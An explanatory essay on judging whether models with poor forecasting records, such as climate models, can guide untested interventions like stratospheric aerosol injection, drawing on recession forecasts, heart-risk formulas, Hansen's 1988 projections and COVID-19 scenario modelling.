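# Using models with poor track records to decide on interventions that have never been tested

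## What do you need from a model when you are deciding whether to act?

A model is a simplified version of a system, usually a set of equations that a computer steps forward in time. Weather services, doctors, central banks and governments use models to work out what a system will do, and sometimes what it would do if they intervened. The second use is difficult when nobody has tried the intervention before and the only available model has often been wrong. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the proposal to cool the Earth by keeping reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, is an example. Nobody has tried it at full scale, so a government considering it would have to rely heavily on climate models, whose accuracy has varied a good deal from one quantity to another.

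How much a poor record should count against the model depends on what the body needs from it.

### Forecast, projection, effect

A doctor can estimate fairly precisely how much a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reduces the risk of a heart attack, even without being able to predict whether or when a given patient will have one. In trials that compared statins with a placebo or no statin and followed patients for six months to six years, the relative risk of heart attack was 0.67. That is a relative reduction of a third and an absolute reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or one heart attack avoided for every 118 people treated.

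The date of the heart attack calls for a *forecast*: a statement of what will happen, which depends on everything that affects the outcome (here arteries, genes, diet, next winter's flu). The answer about the drug is an *intervention effect*: the difference between the outcome with an action and the outcome without it. If Y is the outcome, then

effect = Y(with the action) − Y(without the action).

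A *projection* is a statement of what will happen if stated inputs follow a stated path. The glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, distinguishes projections from forecasts. A climate forecast estimates how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, while a climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario of emissions and land use that may never come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* treats projections as conditional predictions. This matters when judging a model's track record. If emissions took a different path from the one the modellers fed in, a missed projection may not reflect a flaw in the model.

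A climate model estimates an intervention's effect by projecting the climate with the particles and without them, then subtracting one projection from the other. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so nobody will observe the difference. Medical researchers get around this problem by randomly assigning a drug across many patients and comparing the groups, which is impossible with only one planet.

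An analyst can use the same health records to estimate the probability that a woman with certain characteristics will have a stroke next year, or to estimate whether starting a statin would lower that risk. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) argue in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that these tasks need different kinds of support. To predict strokes, an algorithm finds a mapping from records to strokes, and the analyst can measure its accuracy against the strokes that occurred. Estimating the statin's effect requires some knowledge of what causes what, and no score computed from observational records shows whether the estimate is right. Among patients with heart failure, for example, an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but that doesn't mean admitting fewer patients would reduce deaths.

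Hernán and colleagues allow an exception where people know the rules of the system, as in Go or (nearly) in the mechanics of a car. A program that predicts well there can also predict what would follow from a different action. Climate models fall somewhere in the middle. Their core equations for fluid motion and heat hold with or without added particles, but modellers represent clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid with formulas derived partly from observations. On a what-if question, the case for trusting the equations is a good deal better than the case for trusting the formulas.

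Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give a short proof of the underlying reason. If two possible worlds generate exactly the same observable data but differ in the quantity someone wants to know, such as the cooling that a given mass of particles would produce, then any method that gives the right value in the first world will give the same value in the second, where it is wrong. More data of the same kind and more computing power do not solve the problem. A new kind of observation or an added assumption can distinguish the two worlds. Without either, the analyst can only report a range that covers both values.

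### What a track record measures

Researchers often condense a model's record into a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error).

The baseline is a prediction anyone could make without the model, such as the long-run average every time. Here are invented temperatures for four days, in °C, with a long-run average of 21.

| Day | Observed | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
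| 2 | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 | 21 |

The model's squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 4, with a mean of 1.5. The baseline's are 1, 4, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. The skill is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4, so the model's mean squared error is 40 per cent lower than the baseline's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. The score depends heavily on the baseline, so a "poor record" means little unless the baseline is named. If the baseline instead predicts that each day will repeat the one before, and the day before the first was at 21, its mean squared error is 8.75 and the same forecasts score 0.83.

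A high score also doesn't settle what a model's output is good for. *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026) argues that, for AI systems that solve the differential equations of physics, agreement with reference solutions does not in general determine whether an output supports a particular scientific claim.

If a model gives probabilities, its *calibration* also matters, meaning how closely the stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. Of all the days with a stated 30 per cent chance of rain, about 30 per cent should be wet. (Hydrologists and climate modellers also use the word for tuning, which means adjusting parameters until the output matches observations.) A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* covers about 79,500 people in China and includes two American formulas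 for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The two ranked men by risk about equally well, but the older one, the Pooled Cohort Equation (PCE), overestimated men's risk by 34.9 per cent, and the newer one, PREVENT, underestimated it by 29.4 per cent. Either formula would do for deciding which man to see first, but the choice of formula could change whether a man's estimated risk is high enough to justify a drug.

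How much weight a good score deserves also depends on where the data came from. An *out-of-sample test* compares the model with data that modellers did not use to build or adjust it. A match with data they used for tuning is weaker evidence, because they adjusted the model until it matched. *Extrapolation* is using a model under conditions outside the range in which it was built and tested. Using any climate model to predict the effects of a permanent layer of added particles in the stratosphere would be extrapolation.

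*Structural error* comes from wrong or missing processes in the model, and adjusting the model's parameters cannot fix it. The PREVENT heart-risk formula may be an example. It allows for the chance that a patient dies of something else first, but it lumps cancer, overdose, suicide and injury into one category. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* proposes this as one reason the formula underestimates heart risk in Black patients, veterans and people without insurance. The mix of other deaths differs between populations, and the standard ways of rescaling a formula cannot correct for that.

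### Tasks that repeat and tasks that do not

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, sort modelling tasks by whether the model's answers can be checked. In a *weather-like* task, forecasters can compare the model with what happened many times, so they learn how many days ahead they can trust it, and in which seasons. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to allocate it. For a heatwave in Pakistan, a reasonably confident forecast several days ahead left enough time to act. They expect forecasts for some other hazards to have almost no value, but they consider this useful to know, because the group can then set those forecasts aside and decide on other grounds.

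A *climate-like* task offers no such check in the time available for the decision, so the decision has to rely on expert judgement, helped by how well the model reproduces the past. Thompson and Smith take their example from the IPCC's 2013 assessment. Climate models gave a 90 per cent range for global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC judged that the real outcome had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. Scientists who had themselves worked on the models thus raised the chance of landing outside from one in ten to about one in three. Thompson and Smith point out that taking the original range at face value is also a judgement, namely that the structure of the model is perfect.

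"Weather-like" and "climate-like" describe tasks, and the same model can be used for both kinds. Predicting tomorrow's rain is a weather-like task for a model that forecasters check every morning. If someone uses that model to predict rain under a dimmed sun, the morning checks don't test the prediction. SAI is climate-like both because its main consequences would take decades to unfold and because it has no full-scale precedent.

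### Can anyone verify a model?

Regulators want firmer assurance than that. When the US Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste, it defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can establish this for a model of a natural system.

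They argue that to verify a statement is to show that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside the formal statement can affect the result. Natural systems are open. Someone who sincerely says "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper" may still go out in the rain because of a death in the family, which the statement didn't account for. A groundwater model is incomplete in the same way, because the modeller must supply figures for how easily water passes through the rock. These typically come from measurements on a much smaller scale than the model's cells, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions.

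If a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, but the modeller often cannot tell what. A match is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel unnoticed. Sosa and Betancourt express this problem in symbols. If a model implies an observation and the observation occurs, concluding that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Observations can confirm a model only by degrees, by making it more probable.

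Oreskes and colleagues also considered how models are tested in practice. Some hydrologists split their data, tuned the model on one part and "verified" it on the other. The model usually fit the second part badly, so they adjusted the parameters again and no longer had an out-of-sample test. In one review of five follow-up studies of such models, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are mainly useful for guiding further study, for instance by exploring "what if" questions to find where more data are needed.

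The argument that no model can be verified seems right, but it gives a decision-maker little to go on. It applies equally to the statin trials and, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, to every general claim about the natural world. A regulator who accepts it still does not know whether a particular model is good enough. In 1996, Rykiel found the literature on testing ecological models divided between people who thought validation was essential and people who thought it was impossible. Part of that disagreement is probably about what "validation" means.

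### Adequate for which purpose?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that "confirming the model" is the wrong replacement. *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2020) argues that modellers simplify deliberately, so they usually know from the outset that the model as a whole is false, and there is little sense in gathering evidence for its truth. Trying to confirm the model is also risky in practice, because if people treat a good fit with observations as support for the model in general, they will trust other results that the fit does not support. Parker proposes that evaluators instead test the hypothesis that model M is adequate for purpose P.

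She defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use covers who the users are, what method they follow and in what circumstances. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it, following their own procedure in a climate like today's, to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will pass a preset hazardous level within 48 hours. If the procedure or the climate changes, the claim that the model is adequate becomes a new hypothesis, which needs its own evidence. Biologists have taken up the view as well. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) argues that the criteria for a model's success should depend on whether it serves to describe, explain or predict.

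The main objection is that this asks too much of evaluators. They have to consider the model, its target, its users, their method, the circumstances and the goal together, and very often they will be unable to say whether the model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised this objection about long-term climate projections. He proposed that evaluators ask instead whether a model's results show real possibilities, meaning, roughly, outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that showing what is possible is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve, so evaluators who cannot settle whether a model is adequate for one purpose can turn to a related, less demanding one. If they cannot tell whether it is adequate for any purpose that interests them, she attributes that to the state of knowledge, not to a defect in her view.

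That reply saves the view but makes it less useful to a government deciding whether to use SAI. Learning that a severe regional drought is possible doesn't tell the government how much weight to give that possibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who find the possibility reading unhelpful for decisions for much the same reason. It also records a second objection of Katzav's, which looks harder to answer. Researchers often have to rely on climate model results to judge what sort of fit with the past would count as evidence that a model is adequate for the future, so the tests of the models depend on the models themselves.

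If Parker is right, a model can't be graded in general, and it may be good enough for one decision but not for another. The IPCC has very high confidence that current climate models reproduce the historical trend in global temperature well enough to help attribute the warming to human activity. But their grids are too coarse to capture how hills and land cover alter the climate of a particular valley, so a town planning its drainage needs more than these models.

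Which of two models is better can also depend on whether you are predicting an outcome or deciding whether to act. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, which covered nearly 300,000 American patients, the newer heart-risk formula, PREVENT, was close to perfectly calibrated, while the older one, the PCE, substantially overestimated risk. PREVENT is therefore the better choice for predicting heart disease among patients as doctors now treat them. But deciding whether to start a statin requires an estimate of the patient's risk without one. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, PREVENT underestimated risk among people not taking statins, while the PCE was close in all but the highest-risk group. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people who don't take statins may differ in other ways from people who do, but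 it suggests that the PCE is the better guide to prescribing statins despite its worse overall record.

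## How is a model tested against the past?

Most evidence about whether a model is good enough for a particular use comes from comparing its output with past events. A *hindcast* is a model run for a past period whose outcome the modellers already know. Climate modellers start a simulation in the nineteenth century, feed in the changes in greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic dust since then, and check whether the simulated climate warms as the real one did. Economists can run a recession model over past decades in a similar way. Recessions are a good example because economists have published forecasts for decades and because, as Chalaux and Turner (2023) point out in *Doombot Recession Outlook*, forecasters' biggest errors come from failing to predict recessions.

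### The steps, with recessions as the example

The evaluator starts by choosing the quantity that matters for the decision, which takes some care because definitions differ. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) defines a recession as a year in which a country's output falls. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body that dates US recessions, lists one in 2001, although US output grew over that year as a whole. So a model could be right about 2001 by one definition and wrong by the other.

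Climate models reproduce changes in the average surface temperature better than the temperature itself, which is off by several degrees in many regions, as Steele and Werndl (2013) note in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. That error may not matter for predicting how much the world will warm, but it matters for predicting how much ice will melt, because ice melts at a particular temperature. Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* that a model variable and an observed one can share a name and a unit but represent different things. They also advise using several sets of observations, because observations contain errors too.

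Next the evaluator needs a baseline. For economic growth, an obvious one is the average of recent years, which is surprisingly hard to beat. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (2021) found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts two to five years ahead were less accurate than such an average in up to half of countries. For recessions, an even simpler baseline is to predict "no recession" every time, which would be right in 88 per cent of cases in An and colleagues' data.

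The evaluator holds back the later part of the data, fits the model to the earlier part and runs it forward. If the evaluator held back random quarters instead, the model might be fitted to the spring and autumn of 2008 and tested on the summer between them. It could do well just by filling the gap, but a real forecaster never has data from the following quarter.

One cut-off date gives only one such test. Evaluators get more by using a *rolling origin*. They fit the model to data up to, say, the end of 2004, predict the next two years, then move the cut-off forward by a quarter and repeat. Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon (2025), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*, did this for 20 countries with five statistical methods, including their own algorithm, Doombot.

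Analysts can also use past data to test methods for estimating an intervention's effect. In *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation*, Gevorgyan, Kalogeropoulos and Alexopoulos (2026) estimate the effect of Proposition 99, a tobacco-control measure that California introduced after 1988, by using other states to estimate what would have happened in California without it. To check the method, they pick a fake start date before the real one, hide California's data from after that date and predict it. Nothing happened on the fake date, so any gap between prediction and outcome is the method's error. This tests only the prediction of what would happen without the intervention. Testing a predicted effect requires someone to try the intervention.

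Finally the evaluator scores the predictions and compares them with the baseline and with rival models. For probabilities, a common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a guest post on an economics blog, uses it to score predictions from 2022 to early 2026, made twelve months ahead by models whose author had fitted them only to data up to 2021.

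The choice of score can change which model ranks best. Of the five methods Chalaux and colleagues tested, a machine-learning method that pooled data from all the countries was among the best when any probability above 15 per cent counted as predicting a recession. It came last when the threshold was 50 per cent, because it rarely gave a probability that high. It would be of little use to a government that acts only when a recession is more likely than not.

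### The recession record

An and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of 1,306 country-years, 153 were recessions. The table shows how well the average forecast of private economists did at four points in time. A miss is a recession year for which the average forecast did not predict a fall in output. The last column gives the skill score from the previous section, with each wrong call counted as one error. The baseline always predicts no recession, so it is wrong 153 times.

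| Forecast made in | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | −0.02 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | −0.03 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 0.37 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.56 |

So until the recession year had begun, the forecasts were slightly less accurate about recessions than always predicting that none would happen. In April of the year before a recession, economists expected growth of about 3 per cent on average, and actual growth was nearly six percentage points lower. By October they had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. The IMF's own forecasts from that April missed 147 of the 153 recessions.

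Forecasters who miss a recession may still have seen the danger. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of 3 per cent growth and a 20 per cent chance of a 3 per cent fall will sensibly forecast the average, which is 1.8 per cent growth. If the recession comes, that counts as a miss. Probabilities would be a fairer test, but forecasters did badly on those too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) examined the probabilities of falling output that US professional forecasters gave between 1968 and 2019. The probabilities they gave four quarters ahead were hardly any higher before a fall in output than at other times.

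Economists have made mistakes in both directions when forecasting recessions. According to a Financial Times article quoted in TheMoneyIllusion's *The year of living dangerously*, the consensus had not forecast any US recession since 1970 until it forecast one for 2023. *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed* (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, 2023) reports that the consensus odds of a recession stood at 65 per cent for most of that year, but no recession came.

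The *yield curve*, the pattern of interest rates on government debt of different lengths, also gave a false alarm. Long-term rates are usually higher than short-term ones, and a reversal of that order, called an inversion, used to be a reliable sign of recession in the United States. The curve inverted strongly in 2022. *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (Econbrowser, 2026), which presents a study by the economists Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara, shows that an equation fitted to data up to 2019 then gave a high probability of recession in 2023–24.

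One false alarm doesn't prove much against a model that gave a recession a 65 per cent chance, since such a forecast should fail about one time in three. It does count against Bloomberg's economists, who had put the chance at 100 per cent. *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey, 2025) tested a 2009 yield-curve model on data up to the end of 2023 and found that it still did relatively well at the longer horizons that professional forecasters cover. That is a weak standard, and a model can meet it despite having been wrong about 2023.

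### How the outcome leaks into the model

A hold-out test works only if the held-back data have not influenced the model, and they can do so in several ways, including through data revisions. Statistical offices keep correcting output figures long after first publishing them. Chalaux and colleagues made predictions for June 2008 twice, once with the figures available at the time and once with the latest ones. In the corrected figures, the economies of seven more countries had already begun to shrink in the first quarter of 2008, and this alone raised those countries' predicted recession probabilities by 15 to 30 percentage points. An evaluator who used the corrected figures would credit the model with a warning that nobody could have had in June 2008.

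A modeller's choice of variables is harder to guard against. Chinn and Ferrara tried several explanations for the missing recession, and adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, worked best. The yield curve alone accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in their full US sample, and adding the ratio raises this to 57 per cent. When they fit the equation only to data from before 2020, it still picks up the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and gives no false alarm for 2024.

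That resembles success on an out-of-sample test but is weaker evidence. Stopping the data at 2019 keeps later numbers out of the fit, but when Chinn and Ferrara chose which variables to try, they already knew that no recession had come. They were following a 2020 paper by Borio and colleagues, though, so the idea predates the false alarm it explains.

Readjusting the model using the held-back data has the same effect, as it did for the hydrologists whom Oreskes and colleagues criticised.

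### Tuning and double-counting

Leakage is especially hard to avoid in climate modelling, because everyone who builds a climate model knows roughly how much the Earth has warmed. Modellers also have to choose values for quantities that theory doesn't settle, and they often do so by tuning. The standard example is aerosols, small particles from industry and other sources, which on balance cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. Their *forcing*, or effect on the Earth's energy balance, is so uncertain that modellers routinely set it by fitting the model to past data.

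A good hindcast may then be weak evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose warming equals the climate's sensitivity times the total forcing, and greenhouse gases have so far contributed 3 units of forcing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol forcing | −1 | −2 |
| Sensitivity (°C per unit) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 6 (°C) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
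| Cooling from one extra unit of reflective particles (°C) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both models match past warming exactly, but model B predicts twice as much cooling from stratospheric aerosol injection as model A. A government can't use the fit to past warming to decide which model to believe.

In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, Randall and Wood wrote that if modellers have tuned a model to an observed quantity, agreement with that quantity "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". Using the same data to tune and test a model is called double-counting.

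Steele and Werndl think that the rule is far from obviously true. They use the Bayesian account of evidence, in which data favour one hypothesis over another if the data were more probable under it, and by that ratio. When a model has adjustable settings, the probability of the data is an average over all of them:

Pr(data | model) = sum over settings of Pr(data | setting) × Pr(setting | model).

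The last term is how plausible each setting was before anyone looked at the data. Suppose models X and Y each have four equally plausible settings. The observed temperatures have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under X's settings, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 under Y's. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so the data favour X by two to one, even though one of Y's settings fits best. The modeller can use the same calculation to decide which settings to keep, without counting the data twice.

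Steele and Werndl point to a study by Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) that did roughly this. It compared models with both natural and human influences on the climate to models with only human ones, using a wide range of values for aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity. All the versions that fitted the temperature record about as well as the best one included natural influences. The record also narrowed down the aerosol forcing, which lay between 0 and −1.5 in these versions, although the study had allowed values down to −3.

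The reply holds when researchers have set out the rival models and the range of settings, and have counted the settings that failed. It helps much less if a modelling centre adjusts a model by hand and publishes only the final version, because outsiders can't tell whether they have an X or a Y. In that case the IPCC rule seems a sensible precaution, and a good result on held-back data is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used for tuning.

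Steele and Werndl also describe cases where the data can't support a model at all, even if modellers use separate data for tuning and testing. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as further proof. In the same way, modellers who kept a model because it simulated about the right amount of warming can't count that warming in its favour again. Past data may also be irrelevant to the question. Stainforth and colleagues (2007) argue that forecasts of future climate concern a state the system has never been in, so no past data can tune or confirm a model for it. Other climate scientists disagree. Finally, the calculation above shows only that X does better than Y. Showing that X is right would require the probability of the data under all the models that nobody has thought of, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate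 that.

### How much can a short record show?

Even a clean test says little if there are few outcomes to check. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90 per cent ranges, so that each outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling outside its range. For ten independent outcomes, the chance of exactly k misses is

C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten are misses. This gives 35 per cent for no misses, 39 per cent for one and 19 per cent for two, which leaves 7 per cent for three or more. So about one time in fourteen, a perfectly calibrated model will miss three or more times out of ten.

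A poorly calibrated model can also look well calibrated, and this happens more often. Suppose each outcome has only a two-thirds chance of falling inside a model's 90 per cent range, which is how overconfident the IPCC judged climate models to be about 2100. The model would still miss two or fewer of ten outcomes about 30 per cent of the time.

Long projections supply fewer than ten outcomes. Sixty years of observations contain only two 30-year periods that don't overlap, so they give two independent tests of a 30-year projection. Modellers could start a new projection every year and get 31 comparisons, but neighbouring ones would share 29 of their 30 years and would mostly succeed or fail together. The probability that both independent outcomes fall inside the projections' 90 per cent ranges is 0.81 for the calibrated model and 0.44 for the overconfident one, so two successes would favour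 good calibration by less than two to one. Two misses would favour overconfidence by about eleven to one, so a very short record can do more to discredit a model than to support it.

US recession models have the same difficulty. The economist Scott Sumner counts only four US recessions since 1983. Doombot searches many combinations of variables, and with so few recessions to explain, some combinations will probably fit one country's history by chance. Testing a method on many countries helps, but An and colleagues' 153 recessions are not 153 independent tests either, because one global slump can cause recessions in many countries.

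### When the model has changed since

A model's makers have usually revised it by the time it has a track record. This is almost unavoidable in climate science because, as Stainforth and colleagues note, a model's life cycle is much shorter than the period it forecasts. Projections old enough to check against 30 years of observations come from models that researchers have since replaced.

Doombot has changed much faster. The first version, described in *Doombot*, estimated that the risk of a downturn in mid-2023 was the greatest and most widespread since the 2008 financial crisis. The OECD economists then revised the model, and *Doombot versus other machine‑learning methods for evaluating recession risks in OECD countries* reports that the revised version beat rival algorithms in rolling tests. The 2025 version averages many equations instead of relying on one. Chalaux and colleagues' scores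 for that version cover the 2008 crisis, although nobody was using it then.

The mid-2023 warning therefore came from the first version. The scores for 2008 are for a method of fitting equations to data up to a given date and then predicting what follows. Scoring such a method is reasonable if the test repeats every step at each date, including the selection of variables. Even then, the people who designed the method knew what had happened in 2008.

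Some failures seem to come more from the forecasters than from any model. When economists forecast in April of the year before a recession, they missed all 70 recessions before the Great Recession of the late 2000s and 78 of the next 83. The share they still missed in April of the recession year fell from 64 to 29 per cent, though the later group probably includes 2009, when the slump was obvious by April. An and colleagues suggest several possible causes: late or poor data, models that can't produce large swings, and the fact that forecasters may lose more reputation by being wrong than they gain by being right. New equations would fix only some of these. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, still find an optimistic bias in the IMF's growth forecasts, using data up to January 2024.

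When someone repairs a model after a failure, it is probably fairest to count the failure against the method and the team, and to start the new version's record from zero. By that standard, Chinn and Ferrara's equation with the debt service ratio, which they presented in October 2026, has hardly any record yet. Each quarter without a recession will add a little to it, but the "no recession" baseline gets those quarters right too. A proper test requires a recession, which may take a while to come. The economists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) most often expect the next one to start in 2029 or later, though economists' forecasting record gives little reason to rely on that date.

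## Can a model forecast badly and still be right about the effect of an action?

A forecast can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with how the model estimates an action's effect. Someone deciding whether to act therefore needs to know why the forecast was wrong, as well as by how much.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a climate model simulated more warming over the past 30 years than occurred. The modellers may have used the wrong inputs, for instance by assuming that countries would emit more methane than they did. Chance may have played a part, because the oceans move heat around from decade to decade and can mask some of the warming for years. The simulation may have started with too much or too little heat in the ocean. Or the model may respond wrongly to its inputs, so that it warms too much even with the right emissions and starting state. *Predicting climate change* (Shaw,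 2026) shows a similar split for regional climate predictions, into emissions scenario, natural variability and model error.

Of these, only a wrong response directly affects the estimate of an intervention's effect, because that effect is the response to a changed input. For example, a modeller who guessed wrong about future methane emissions can still estimate roughly how much cooler the world would be if countries emitted less carbon dioxide. The same methane error goes into the runs with and without the carbon dioxide cut, so it largely cancels when the modeller subtracts one from the other.

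That works well if the response is about the same size whatever the starting point, but in epidemics the size depends on the starting point. A vaccination campaign prevents few infections in a town where most people are already immune, so a modeller who starts with the wrong level of immunity will get the campaign's effect wrong too.

### Hansen's 1988 projections

In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published three projections of global temperature. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Hansen's team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared all three with observations up to 2017 and found that Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent.

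Much of that error came from the inputs. Forcing in Scenario B rose 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases that includes refrigerants). If warming is proportional to forcing, the model's warming per unit of forcing was too high by a factor of

1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21,

or about 21 per cent. That is a much smaller error, and it is the one that matters to someone asking what a cut in emissions would achieve.

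Hausfather and colleagues gave Scenario B a skill score of 0.48 for warming over time and 0.79 for warming per unit of forcing, using "no change in temperature" as the baseline. The percentages above give almost the same scores, since 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 and 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The higher score has a wide uncertainty range, from 0.41 to 0.98, partly because nobody has measured past forcing exactly.

They did the same for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten were consistent with observed warming over time, four showed too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. The average skill, however, was 0.69 on both measures, because adjusting for forcing improved the scores of some projections and worsened those of others.

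| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The two projections from 1970 got the temperature right because their errors offset each other. They included only the forcing from carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was somewhat low. They also assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once, ignoring the heat taken up by the deep ocean, so they projected too much warming for that forcing. Anyone who judged Mitchell's model by its forecast would have thought it nearly perfect and then overestimated the cooling from a cut in emissions.

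The adjustment is reliable only when the projected forcing grew at roughly the real rate. Scenario C came from the same model as Scenario B, so its response should have scored about the same, but it scored 0.28. Forcing in Scenario C is roughly constant after 2000, and a planet goes on warming after its forcing stops rising, so dividing warming by forcing gives too high a figure.

The 17 projections cover overlapping periods, so they are far from 17 independent tests. "No change" is an easy baseline to beat in a warming world, although it would have looked sensible in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling. Still, the study is good evidence that climate models have long been roughly right about how global temperature responds to greenhouse gases.

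### When does a bias cancel?

Let f(1) be the model's forecast with the action and f(0) its forecast without it. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the true outcomes in the two cases, and call the model's error in each case its bias:

b(1) = f(1) − Y(1) and b(0) = f(0) − Y(0).

The model's estimate of the effect is then

f(1) − f(0) = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [b(1) − b(0)].

The first bracket is the true effect and the second is the error in the estimate. The error is zero only if the action leaves the bias unchanged, whatever the size of the bias.

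Suppose an action would cool a region from 15°C to 14°C. A model that is 2°C too warm both with and without the action predicts a drop from 17°C to 16°C, so its forecasts are bad but it gets the effect exactly right. Another model correctly predicts 15°C without the action but predicts 14.5°C with it, so it misses half the effect.

Some biases are proportional to the outcome. Suppose a vaccine would reduce hospital admissions from 100,000 to 80,000, and a model overstates both figures by half, giving 150,000 and 120,000. The model correctly estimates a 20 per cent reduction, but it estimates that the vaccine prevents 30,000 admissions when the true figure is 20,000. A health service could use the model to choose the better of two vaccines, but it would overestimate the benefit of either if it relied on the number of admissions prevented.

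For an action that has never been tried, a forecasting record measures only b(0), the model's bias without the action. The case for using a badly biased model therefore depends on a reason, from outside the record, to think that the action would not change the bias.

### COVID-19 projections

Starting in December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together several modelling teams to give health agencies projections months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022.

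The scenarios' assumptions often went out of date. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. To judge the models separately from the scenarios, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant took over and kept the scenarios closest to what happened. In the remaining weeks, the hub's combined projection did clearly better than assuming that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current level. Its 95 per cent ranges were too narrow, containing the outcome about 79 per cent of the time, but a typical single model's ranges contained it only about 40 per cent of the time.

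Some projections failed even when their scenarios were about right. Two rounds in 2021 covered the Delta variant, and their assumptions about how easily it spread bracketed the estimates that most researchers later reached. The projections still missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave, and wrong assumptions about transmissibility can't explain that. Howerton and colleagues attribute the miss to several likely causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people changing their behaviour after a quiet early summer.

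If the models were well calibrated, the most realistic scenarios should have given the best projections. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that some of the hub's accurate projections were lucky.

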